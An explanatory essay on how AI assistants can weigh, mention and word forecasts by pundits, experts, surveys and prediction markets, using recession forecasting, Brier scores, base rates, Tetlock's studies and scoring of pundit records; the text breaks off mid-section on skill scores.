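# How AI assistants should weigh and attribute predictions by pundits and experts

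## What an assistant decides when it passes on a prediction

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about the future, such as who will win an election or whether house prices will fall. An assistant can reason about these questions from data, but much of what it has to go on, from its training or a web search, consists of other people's predictions in newspaper columns, analysts' notes, interviews and surveys of economists. Some of those people are right far more often than others, but it is seldom clear from the text which ones. Deciding how much an assistant should rely on their predictions, and how it should report them, draws on statistics, the philosophy of expertise and the study of forecasting.

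Suppose a user asks in December 2026 whether the United States will have a recession next year. The assistant searches the web and finds a column by a well-known commentator who calls a 2027 recession certain. The commentator is invented, but similar columns are easy to find. In the newsletter post *On Resilience*, Roach (2026) stood by his warning about the risk of a global recession in 2027 and wrote that his framework had "generally served me well in my four decades as a forecaster". In *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*, Pringle (2026) reported for Fortune on a "top economist" who sees trouble building beneath a booming economy.

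### Mention, weight and wording

The assistant has to make three decisions about the column: whether to mention the prediction, how far the prediction should move its own probability of a recession (the number it would give if the user pressed for one), and how to word its report of what the commentator wrote.

These decisions are separate. Suppose the assistant concludes that the commentator's certainty deserves no weight and leaves its own probability of a recession at 15%. That probability is the same whoever asks, but what the answer needs to include depends on the question. If a user simply asks whether a recession is coming, the assistant can answer fully without mentioning the column. It does have to discuss the column with a user who asks, "I read that a recession is certain, is that true?", because the question is about that claim. Someone else may want to know only what this commentator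 expects for 2027, perhaps to prepare for a debate with him. The prediction is then the answer, and the 15% is at most a useful addition.

An assistant can also give weight to evidence without mentioning it. It may base its probability of a recession mostly on how often recessions have occurred in the past, and may leave that out when the user wants a one-line answer.

An assistant can weigh a prediction well and still mislead the user through its wording. It could report the same prediction as "the commentator wrote in November that a 2027 recession is certain", "economists expect a recession in 2027", or "a leading economist has warned of a recession in 2027". The first sentence reports one person's claim, with its date and its strength. The second attributes that claim to economists in general. The third drops the certainty, adds the praise "leading", and uses "warned", which suggests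 the danger is real. A user could form quite different expectations from these sentences, although the assistant's own estimate is the same.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, asks an assistant to describe significant views fairly and to "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". These two criteria can conflict, since many people may believe a famous pundit's forecast that has little evidence behind it. The document treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as lying by omission, which bears on whether an assistant should mention a prediction. It also lists predictions of future states among the causes of uncertainty, and asks the assistant to express uncertainty in ordinary conversational language, with percentages only if someone requests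 them. It gives the least guidance on how much weight a prediction should get, because its section on objectivity prefers "reliable sources" but does not define what would make a forecaster reliable.

That text dates from October 2025, and OpenAI wrote in it that its production models did not yet fully reflect the rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision on August 18, 2026, that clarified, among other things, how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "Since a recession is certain, should I sell my shares?" contains such a premise.

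### How a prediction differs from a reported fact

An assistant that handles news well finds a reputable source, checks that it supports the claim, and cites it. This works for facts because people can check them. If a newspaper misreports last quarter's growth, readers can compare its figure with the official release, and the paper will probably print a correction. Its reputation for getting such figures right rests on many past reports in which readers could have found an error.

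A user can check today whether a commentator made a prediction, but not whether it will come true. If an assistant links to a column that calls a recession certain, the link shows only that the commentator said so. The citation looks the same as one that supports a factual claim, though, so a user may take it as support for the forecast itself.

Later events often do not correct this. Most pundits have no published track record, and by the end of 2027 readers will have moved on to columns about 2028. Even a diligent reader learns little from one outcome. A recession would not refute a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance, since 20% events should happen one time in five. If a commentator called a recession in 2027 certain, a year without one would show that he was wrong to be certain, but a recession would not show that his certainty was justified.

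Readers can immediately see a pundit's byline, job title, outlet and decades of experience, but they can't see how accurate the pundit has been unless someone has counted how many past predictions came true. Language models respond to those visible signs of prestige, so the imbalance matters for assistants as well as human readers.

### Who is making the prediction

"Experts predict a recession" can refer to sources that have little in common. A pundit, such as the commentator in the example, comments on public affairs in the media and makes predictions there, with or without expert training. Pundits choose their own topics and wording, and nobody requires them to give a number or a date.

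A subject expert studies the matter for a living but may forecast only when asked. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), a blog post on a poll of macroeconomists dated November 30, gives a sense of what such experts expected. When asked when the next recession would start, they most often chose 2029 or later. That is quite different from "certain in 2027", but it doesn't give the probability of a recession starting in 2027, because a quarter of the panel could have picked that year and "2029 or later" could still have been the most common answer.

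Professional forecasters usually give their forecasts as numbers for fixed dates. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia surveys a panel of them every quarter. In its *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), which had 32 participants, the average probability of a fall in real GDP was 21.5% for the first quarter of 2027, 22.0% for the second and 20.8% for the third. Chinn (2026), in *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth*, summed up the following round as continued growth with a low probability of negative growth. These numbers are useful, but a user can't look up how good a particular panellist is by name. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* page, the bank publishes individual responses under identification numbers to keep them confidential, so a reader can follow the forecasts under one number but can't tell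 who made them.

A prediction market's forecast has no author. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. If a contract that pays one dollar if there is a recession in 2027 trades at 20 cents, the market's estimate is roughly 20%. The operator has to write down what counts as a recession before trading starts, which few columnists do when they predict one.

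Other predictions come from interested parties, who stand to gain if others believe them. Obvious examples are a company head who forecasts booming demand for the company's product and a fund manager who forecasts a crash after betting on one. They may know more than any outsider, but they have a reason to say the same thing whether or not it is true. Interested parties can also turn up in unexpected places, such as reader comments. The first comment under Chinn's post offered a further argument about the survey's odds and linked to a news story. The writer disclosed being an AI agent doing circulation work for the story's publisher. An assistant that retrieves the page takes in the comment along with the survey.

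The same source can belong to more than one of these groups. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, has an economist on the Philadelphia panel and also predicted the "deep and painful" recession in the headline of Pringle's article. Its economist gives the panel probabilities for named quarters, while the headline has neither a probability nor a date.

### What would count as a recession

Nobody can score the commentator until someone settles what he predicted. Resolution means deciding, by criteria fixed in advance, whether a predicted event happened. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, is the usual authority on US recessions. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that is spread across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee has no fixed formula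 and weighs several monthly measures, such as employment, income and industrial production.

The press often defines a recession more simply, as two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. The two rules disagree about 2001, when the committee found a recession although GDP did not fall for two quarters in a row. A pundit who had predicted a recession for that year would have been right by the committee's rule and wrong by the press's. Other predictions that sound alike differ even more. A single negative quarter, which the Philadelphia panel forecasts, is not a recession under either rule. Roach's warning was about the world economy, and he says past world recessions were normally associated with growth below 2.5%. World growth could fall below that level without a US recession, and a US recession could happen without world growth falling that far.

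It can also take months to find out whether a prediction was right. A recession begins after a peak in economic activity, and the committee announced the last six peaks four to twelve months after they occurred. It announced the December 2007 peak on December 1, 2008. If a recession begins in late 2027, the commentator's readers may have to wait until late 2028 to learn that he was right.

### Base rates

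A base rate is how often events of a given kind happen, before anything is known about the particular case. The NBER's list of peaks gives a rough base rate for recessions. Six began in the 47 years from 1980 to 2026, which is 13% of years. This assumes that no new recession begins in 2026, which the NBER's committee could still contradict. Nine of the 47 calendar years, or 19%, had at least one month of recession.

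The difference comes from recessions that continued from one year into the next. If the economy is still growing at the end of 2026, a recession in 2027 would have to start that year, so the count of starts fits the user's question better. Leaving out the three years that began during a recession raises the figure slightly, to six in 44, or 14%. None of these counts makes a recession close to certain. Six recessions are also a small sample, and the economy of 2027 may differ from that of 1990 in ways that matter. The assistant can start from the base rate, but it still has to consider what it knows about 2027.

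### Scoring probabilities

The standard measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores are averaged over many predictions, and lower is better. If there is no recession, a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.81 (0.9 squared), and one who gave it 60% scores 0.36. If there is a recession, they score 0.01 and 0.16. The bolder forecaster does better by 0.15 if the recession comes, but worse by 0.45 if it does not. The commentator's "certain", read as 100%, scores 0 if the event happens and 1, the worst possible score, if it does not.

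The measure comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. Squaring the error achieves this. Suppose a forecaster thinks a recession has a 60% chance. If she says 60%, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she exaggerates to 90%, it is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse. In general, a forecaster who believes *p* and states *q* adds (*q* − *p*)² to her expected score, so she does best by stating what she believes. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Brier's original version added the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2 and its values were twice those given here.

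A Brier score needs a benchmark, and the base rate is the natural choice. Imagine a pundit who said every year from 1980 to 2026 that a recession was certain to begin within the year. He would have been wrong 41 times out of 47, for an average score of 0.87. Someone who ruled out a recession every year would have scored 0.13. Someone who gave the base rate of 13% every year would have scored 0.11 without knowing any economics. This comparison slightly favors the base rate, because nobody in 1980 knew what the frequency would be. Brier made the same point about rain and suggested that forecasters use the best estimate from past records.

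Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. In Brier's check of 85 rain forecasts, it rained only half the time when forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, so a single column about 2027 isn't enough to measure it. Calibration also isn't enough by itself, because the person who says 13% every year is well calibrated over the whole period but gives the same forecast for 2008 as for 2014.

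Log-odds are another useful scale for judging how far a probability should move. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 60% has about 0.4, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. Going from 90% to 99% therefore takes about six times as much evidence as going from 50% to 60%, although the two steps are almost equal in percentage points. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale, and evidence that doubles the odds adds 0.7 from any starting point. The base rate of six in 47 corresponds to odds of 6 to 41, or log-odds of −1.9, and doubling those odds would raise the probability from 13% to 23%.

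The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so an assistant that took the commentator's "certain" literally could never lower its estimate, whatever the data showed later. People who write "certain" usually mean some lower probability, and the assistant has to guess which.

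## How pundits' predictions are scored and what the scores show

To judge how much weight to give a commentator's "certain", an assistant would need to know how often the things he called certain came true. Finding out would mean going through years of columns and interviews, deciding which sentences were predictions, and checking each one against events. That takes dozens of small choices, each of which can make the commentator look better or worse.

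*Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, by Donaldson, Doubleday and three other students at Hamilton College, scores predictions by 26 American columnists, TV commentators and politicians. It explains nearly every choice the students made, so it is a good guide to the procedure. The study covers September 2007 to December 2008, when Barack Obama beat Hillary Clinton for the Democratic nomination and then John McCain for the presidency.

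### Turning talk into a record

The scorer needs a fair sample of everything the person said, because people remember the spectacular predictions. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that experts who see everything through one big idea made an outsized share of the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years, but have worse "batting averages" than others. A fan who collects hits and a critic who collects blunders can reach opposite verdicts from accurate quotes. The students avoided this problem by picking columns at random, normally 20 per columnist. For guests on the Sunday talk shows, they included every appearance, or a random 20 if there were more.

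To find the predictions in these texts, the students drew up a dictionary of predictive words such as "will" and "probably". They dropped "would" because speakers mostly used it for hypotheticals. A prediction also had to be testable, which ruled out the columnist Maureen Dowd's remark that Obama "will never be at his best around Hillary". Many of the remaining predictions were safe bets. David Brooks of the New York Times got seven correct predictions from a single column on financial regulation, including that somebody would put oversight of the economy in place. Pundits could therefore raise their scores by stating the obvious or repeating a correct prediction, and lower them by repeating a wrong one. Senator Lindsey Graham, a close friend of McCain, kept finding new ways to say that McCain would win, and the students thought this damaged his score further.

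Many predictions have no date, so the scorer has to supply one. Suppose a columnist writes that a recession "is coming". If recessions begin in 13% of years, as they have since 1980, and each year is independent of the last, the chance of one beginning is 13% within a year and 94% within 20 years. The scorer's choice of deadline can therefore determine whether the columnist is scored as right or wrong. One of the Hamilton columnists, Cal Thomas, wrote that the next terrorist attack was "coming soon", and when none had come, the students counted that against him.

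The resolution criterion leaves just as much room for judgment. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because within five years deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, would obviously do better than they did. The website behind AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. Its written criterion is whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and their number grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That is a fair test of the advice to stop training them, but it doesn't test whether software had become better at reading scans, which is the part of the claim that had a deadline. Scoring that part would mean comparing the error rates of programs and doctors in 2021.

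A Brier score requires a number, but pundits mostly use words. The students rated each predictive word from 1 (it will not happen) to 5 (it absolutely will), with 3 for a hedge, and averaged their individual ratings for each new word. If one scorer reads "likely" as 60% and another as 85%, the same failed prediction gets a penalty of 0.36 under the first reading and 0.72 under the second. Either reading is defensible, but the scorer has to choose one before looking at the outcome. Otherwise, the scorer may decide that a favourite's failed "likely" meant little more than "perhaps". The students' final ranking used only the direction of each prediction, so "probably" and "certainly" counted the same.

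A conditional prediction can be scored only if its condition is met. When a columnist writes that a recession will follow if the central bank raises interest rates, and the bank does not raise them, the prediction is neither right nor wrong. The students were right to leave such cases out, but their stated reason, that the whole statement becomes "by default inaccurate" when the condition fails, is a mistake in logic. A hostile scorer could count these cases as misses or quote the prediction without its "if". But a pundit can also use conditions to avoid being scored. Bob Herbert of the New York Times described what both a President Clinton and a President Obama would do, so several of his predictions went unscored.

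The students assigned each person to two analysts, who worked separately and then agreed on a final list, and they recorded a reference for every outcome. Their scale had no value between "happened" and "didn't happen", which treated near misses harshly. For example, Thomas predicted that the Nobel Peace Prize would go to Bill Clinton as a political statement once George W. Bush had left office. The prize went to Obama, and many would say it was for that reason. The students called the prediction close, but their scale gave them no way to score it as close.

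### What the Hamilton counts show

For each person, the students subtracted wrong predictions from right ones, divided by the total and multiplied by ten. The economist and columnist Paul Krugman came first, with 15 right, one wrong and one hedged, for a score of 8.2. Thomas came last at −8.7, with one right and 14 wrong. The students then tested whether each person's number of correct predictions differed from what a coin flip would produce. Six people did better than a coin flip, four did worse, and the students could not distinguish the other 16 from chance, in many cases because those people had made so few predictions.

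The coin-flip results depend heavily on how hedges are counted. A hedge counts as zero in the ranking but as a failure in the coin-flip test, because Donaldson and colleagues compared correct predictions with all predictions. George Will of the Washington Post had 18 right, 14 wrong and 16 hedged, so the test put him among the four who did worse than a coin flip even though he was right more often than wrong. Sam Donaldson of ABC, with seven right, nine wrong and nine hedged, is in that group for much the same reason. Without the hedges, a test of the same kind puts only Graham and Thomas clearly below a coin flip, and nine people above it instead of six.

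The study's totals are better than its reputation suggests. The students recorded 472 predictions, although the counts in their profiles add up to 436, of which 229 were right, 130 wrong and 77 hedged. Excluding the hedged predictions, 64% were right. The students nevertheless concluded that such forecasters are "no better than a coin flip", partly because people with more predictions tended to score closer to zero. Only a few people had many predictions, so that trend is weak evidence. The 64% isn't strong evidence of skill either, because some predictions are easy, such as that the government will respond to a financial crisis. A better benchmark would be what a well-informed reader expected at the time, but nobody recorded that.

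Hamilton College's own magazine misreported the result. According to its article *Welcome to beat the press*, only nine of the 26 could do better than a coin toss. But nine is the number the students rated "good", meaning a score above 5, and three of those nine had not passed the coin-flip test. An assistant that relies on the magazine instead of the paper will repeat the wrong figure.

The students found that liberals predicted better than conservatives. Staff and students of the college's government department rated each person on a nine-point scale from conservative to liberal, and this rating was the strongest predictor of accuracy in the students' analysis. The students repeated the analysis without predictions about the November election, in case Democrats had scored well only by predicting Democratic victories in a year when Democrats won. The gap remained, but the remaining predictions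 came from the same 16 months and the same 26 people, during a financial crisis under a Republican president. The students were reluctant to extend the result to other periods and suggested that conservatives might have done well between 2000 and 2007. An assistant that gave conservative forecasters less weight because of this result would be relying on one election cycle.

### Experts who answered set questions

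Pundits choose what to predict, which makes their scores hard to compare. Harford (2026), an economist and columnist, illustrates this in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* with two questions: whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month, and whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. A forecaster who answers only questions as easy as the first will have an excellent record.

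Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the questions themselves. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported on two decades of such work. According to *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011), about 280 volunteers, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, answered questions such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same. Their jobs involved some forecasting. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, adds that they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field. They answered anonymously, so the study can't show how a particular pundit did.

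Gardner and Tetlock put the number of predictions at 28,000, while other accounts give 82,361. The larger figure is about three times the smaller, as it would be if one count included each question once and the other included a separate probability for each of three possible outcomes.

The average expert did only slightly better than a "dart-throwing chimp", Tetlock's name for a forecaster who gives every outcome the same probability. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists the scores from the book on a scale where the average expert is at zero and higher is better:

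| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models using past values of several variables | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of the case's own trend | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of the case's own trend | 0.025 |
| "Foxes" | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0 |
| Base rate for the whole period, later events included | 0 |
| Equal probabilities ("chimp") | −0.01 |
| "Hedgehogs" | −0.025 |
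| Base rate from the recent past, narrow version | −0.025 |
| Base rate from the recent past, broad version | −0.045 |

Extrapolation here means using a simple formula that predicts more of the same. Such formulas beat the experts, and proper statistical models beat everyone. The models accounted for 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while the best human forecasters could account for about 20%. The last two rows show how base rates did on these questions. A frequency taken from the recent past did worse than equal probabilities, and the base rate matched the experts only when it included events that nobody could have known about when the forecasts were made.

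Tetlock then looked for what separated better experts from worse ones. Education, years of experience and access to classified information made no significant difference. Better-known experts tended to do slightly worse. According to Overcoming Bias, neither this tendency nor any other link between accuracy and an expert's background was statistically significant, although people often repeat the finding about fame as a firm result. That finding is good evidence against trusting a forecaster more because he is famous, but weak evidence for trusting him less.

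Style of thinking made a clearer difference. Tetlock divided experts into foxes and hedgehogs, after a line of ancient Greek poetry, popularized by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs apply one big idea to many subjects and are quick to call things certain or impossible. Foxes draw on many sources and change their minds more easily. Foxes predicted better than random guessing, while hedgehogs predicted worse. Foxes also did better in their own field than outside it. Hedgehogs did worse in their own field, and those with extreme political views did worst of all.

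Gardner and Tetlock note that hedgehogs and foxes even write differently. Hedgehogs say "moreover" more often than "however", and foxes fill their explanations with "although" and "but". An assistant can see these words in a column, but it can't see the writer's track record there. The words would be easy to fake, though, and the groups overlap, so a column full of "moreover" is weak evidence about its writer. The hedgehog style is better for getting on television. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that diffidence was the wrong strategy for an expert who wanted media attention.

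The study also gives a rough idea of how often experts' confident predictions come true. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with Gardner, about 15% of the events that experts had given little or no chance did happen, and about 27% of the "sure things" did not. A "sure thing" from that group therefore happened about 73% of the time. The invented commentator's "certain" predictions could come true more or less often than that.

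### Why this does not show that experts know nothing

People soon reduced the 2005 result to the slogan that specialists barely beat chimps, which still appears in newspaper columns and which an assistant will have seen many times. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), objected early. He had a stake, since much of his own research defends experts against public opinion, but his argument is good. Tetlock had left out questions that experts would find "dumb", and with them most of what experts agree on. The study therefore shows that experts are overconfident about disputed questions, but it does not measure how often they are right about what their field considers settled. The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that this was a fine hypothesis and that somebody should test it.

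Two years later, in Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, Caplan added that the questions were too easy for the chimp because Tetlock had divided the possible answers into a few reasonable categories. Suppose a question about next year's growth offers "below 1%", "1% to 3%" and "above 3%". A chimp picking at random has one chance in three of being right. If it had to name a figure itself, it might say 40%, a mistake no economist would make. The chimp benefits from the fact that writing the three options already took some expertise.

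The study also compared experts with psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, who did far worse than the experts and worse than random guessing. Collins remarks in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that commentary on the book rarely mentions this. It was the book's only major comparison of experts with laypeople, and undergraduates don't represent the general public. Gardner and Tetlock think extra knowledge stops improving political and economic forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of a good news magazine. A professor may therefore forecast hardly better than someone who follows the news closely, though far better than someone who doesn't follow it.

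Tetlock himself has resisted the slogan. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he called the use of his book to dismiss experts on Brexit "a somewhat dangerous misreading". He also told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts are very good at posing questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options. An assistant can therefore use an expert's account of how a recession might start but take the probability of a recession from another source.

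### Psychologists in the pandemic

In the spring of 2020, journalists asked psychologists how COVID-19 would change society. For *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists’ Judgments*, Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023) collected 719 statements by 213 psychologists from 169 news articles. About 28% were predictions, and the rest described what was already happening. In 27% of cases, the psychologist was speaking outside their own field. Almost half the statements came without any reason, and of those that gave one, only 21% referred to research.

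In April and May 2020, the researchers asked 717 scientists, about 80% of them psychologists, to predict whether things such as depression, loneliness and trust would rise or fall in the United States. This made the predictions comparable and gave each one a date. The accuracy figures therefore apply to survey answers, many of them probably quick and intuitive, and not to the quotations in the press.

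After six months the scientists had the direction right 50.5% of the time, which is no better than chance. Accuracy varied widely by topic. On depression 89% were right and on political polarisation 73%, but only 17% were right on loneliness and 13% on life satisfaction. After twelve months, with data for five topics, the average fell to 35.1%. Some results depended heavily on the deadline. The share of scientists who were right about depression fell from 89% at six months to 9% at twelve.

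A group of 394 Americans without the training did about as well as the scientists. The analysis favoured no difference over some difference by a factor of 95. Scientists who considered themselves experts on a topic did no better either. The difficulty of seeing the future doesn't fully explain these results, because a new group of scientists, asked in the autumn what had changed over the previous six months, got 51.9% right. Most had no data yet and relied on their impressions.

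These percentages come from hundreds of people but only ten topics, and people tended to be wrong about the same ones, so the average might have been 40% or 60% with ten other topics. Hutcherson and colleagues acknowledge that the number of topics limits what they can conclude. The results were slightly better for experts in a larger project the same year. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023) found that social scientists were on average no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecast of a public sample. But those with scientific expertise in the topic did better, as did those who used simple models and based their forecasts on past data. When an article explains how a forecaster arrived at a prediction, that may be more useful to an assistant than the forecaster's job title.

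In March 2021, Hutcherson and colleagues asked 203 Americans whose predictions about such changes they would trust. The respondents expected psychologists to be more accurate than politicians, ordinary people and most other kinds of scientist.

### Predictions about AI

Forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd reckons that readers would have done well to interpret their "six months" as six to 18 months.

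Todd also scored his own predictions. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. By his account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation was still to come when he wrote. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median predicted date for such a feat was about 2054. However, his forecast of the leading companies' revenue may turn out too high, and he and most others were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

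Most of the misses have a common cause. In early 2025, Todd writes, it was unclear whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, and many of his forecasts assumed something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend held, so forecasts on many benchmarks were too low. A dozen misses may therefore reflect a single failure of judgement. For the same reason, superforecasters' poor results on AI are weak evidence of how they would do on elections, though they do show that a good record in one field need not carry over to a field that is changing quickly.

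The small record kept by AI Forecast Ledger seems to show the opposite. On September 4, 2026, it listed 11 forecasts. Five had been settled, one as a hit and four as misses. The hit was the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses all predicted too much too soon. They were Hinton's remark on radiologists, the predictions that AI would write 90% of code and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

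The two results are compatible. The site aims to log the "loudest" public predictions, and predictions of gradual change rarely attract that much attention. Three of the four misses also had a 2025 deadline, and hit-or-miss scoring treats an event that happens three months late the same as one that never happens. Todd compared numbers, so he could see how far off each forecast was and in which direction. Neither collection is a random sample of what people said about AI, and people can quote whichever one supports their view of whether AI is overhyped.

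Luu reviewed the predictions of Ed Zitron, the AI sceptic he most often saw people cite, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* Luu's worked example is a talk from November 2024 in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology companies no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it was 30% higher than a year earlier. Zitron also named Microsoft and Google's parent company, which both grew by double digits each year too.

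Zitron set no date, and Luu concedes that one could say Meta is dying but hasn't died yet. He thinks this would go against the spirit of the claim, and the revenue figures support him, at least on growth. Luu also discloses that he used to work at Google, holds index funds and has some early-stage investments. Readers need to know an auditor's interests because the auditor picks the examples and the criteria. Luu cautions that someone could have the same record as Zitron with reasonable arguments that didn't work out, or be right every time for bad reasons.

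### Scoring by machine

All of this takes so much labour that few people have a record, but language models could change that. Schnurr (2025) built a system that scored years of predictions on All-In, a podcast in which four investors discuss business and politics. The system transcribes the episodes, identifies the speakers and extracts their predictions. A language model then searches the web and grades each prediction, with citations. The grades include "right", "wrong" and separate categories for unclear cases and predictions that are still open. Overall, most of the hosts did not do much better than a coin flip. One host, Jason Calacanis, improved from 40% accuracy in 2020 to 68% in 2025.

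To check for bias, Schnurr had two models from rival companies, GPT-5.1 and Grok-4.1, grade the predictions. They agreed on 89% of the right-or-wrong grades. Where they disagreed, Grok was more likely to mark the prediction as wrong, so a host's accuracy score depends somewhat on which model is grading.

The two models' 89% agreement on right-or-wrong grades is consistent with very different error rates. Exactly one model is wrong each time they disagree, so disagreement on 11% of grades means their error rates average at least 5.5%. If they made mistakes independently and equally often, each would be correct about 94% of the time, since 0.94² + 0.06² is roughly 0.89. But there is little reason to think the mistakes are independent. Both models learned from much the same text, and both may find the same misleading article when they search. If they made the same error on another 20% of predictions,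 they would still agree 89% of the time, but their error rates would average about 25%. Only a comparison with careful human grading of a random sample could distinguish these cases.

Agreement on grades also doesn't show that the earlier steps were done correctly. If the system misses a host's vaguest predictions, or splits one claim into five, two graders who receive the same faulty list can still agree on the grades. For example, AI Forecast Ledger had two models do blind checks of the verdict on Hinton's prediction about radiologists. Both confirmed that the rule had been applied correctly, but the rule was about jobs and the dated part of his claim was about skill.

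Calacanis's improvement needs similarly careful interpretation, because a prediction made in 2025 could be graded by November 2025 only if it came due within months, while predictions from 2020 had five years in which to fail. The hosts may also have moved to topics that are easier to predict. Schnurr published the code, so anyone who doubts a grade can look up the quotation and sources behind it. Most pundits' own accounts of their records don't allow this kind of checking.

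## Judging a forecaster from a short or missing record

Even a carefully graded record can be too short to show much. Suppose a commentator has made ten checkable predictions, and seven came true. Someone who guessed by flipping a coin would get seven or more right 17% of the time. The commentator may be good, but ten predictions are too few for an assistant to expect him to be right 70% of the time from now on.

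### Shrinking a hit rate towards the group

Shrinkage means pulling an estimate from few data towards the average of the group it belongs to. For hits and misses, the usual formula treats knowledge of the group as a stock of earlier predictions. If the group's average hit rate is *m*, that knowledge is worth *n₀* predictions, and the forecaster has been right *k* times out of *n*, then

estimated hit rate = (*n₀* × *m* + *k*) / (*n₀* + *n*)

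Statisticians call this the beta-binomial model. It assumes that true hit rates across the group follow a beta distribution, and that each forecaster's predictions come true independently of one another.

Suppose forecasters in a group are right half the time on average, and we give that average the same weight as 20 predictions. A forecaster from the group who gets seven out of ten right then has an estimated hit rate of (10 + 7) / (20 + 10), or 57%. One who gets 70 out of 100 right has an estimated hit rate of (10 + 70) / (20 + 100), or 67%. Both have a raw hit rate of 70%, but the longer record moves the estimate further from the group's average. It also narrows the plausible range for the forecaster's true hit rate, from 39–74% after ten predictions to 58–75% after 100.

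When a record is short, the estimate of a forecaster's accuracy depends heavily on which group he is placed in. The Hamilton College pundits were right in 64% of the predictions they didn't hedge. If the commentator belongs with them, his seven out of ten gives an estimate of 66%, instead of the 57% he would get in a group of forecasters who are right half the time. One more correct prediction would have raised the estimate by only three points.

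The value of *n₀* depends on how much the members of the group differ. A prior centered on a 50% hit rate and worth 20 predictions implies that about two thirds of members have true hit rates between 39% and 61%. If members are more alike than that, an unusual record is more likely to be luck, so *n₀* should be larger.

### How many predictions it takes

A pundit who is right 60% of the time on questions that a coin-flipper gets half right would be worth knowing about, but it takes about 194 predictions to tell her from the coin-flipper. That figure assumes a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means that the test wrongly singles out a coin-flipper, as better or worse than chance, one time in 20. It also assumes 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting the 60% forecaster. The calculation is

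*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

With 194 predictions, a coin-flipper's hit rate typically differs from 50% by 3.6 points, and 1.96 times that puts the test's upper cut-off at 57%. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time will score above 57% about four times in five. To have the same chance of passing the test, a 70% forecaster needs 47 predictions and a 55% forecaster needs about 780, or 15 years of weekly columns with one checkable prediction in each.

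The Hamilton pundits made about 17 predictions each, on average. With so few, the same kind of test would detect a forecaster who is right 60% of the time in only 13% of cases, so we can't tell whether the 16 pundits whom the students couldn't distinguish from chance have any forecasting skill.

These numbers also assume that the predictions are independent, and pundits' predictions often aren't. Todd's misses on AI, for example, mostly had one cause. Similarly, ten predictions that all depend on who wins one election provide little more evidence about a forecaster than one prediction does.

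### Why a hit rate needs a benchmark

Someone who said "no recession will begin" every year from 1980 to 2026 would have been right 41 times out of 47, or 87%. Shrinking that rate towards 50% still gives 76%, and his record would easily pass a test against a coin flip. But he has no skill, because he makes the same forecast every year and is usually right only because recessions are rare.

A skill score corrects for this by comparing a forecaster's Brier score with that of a benchmark:

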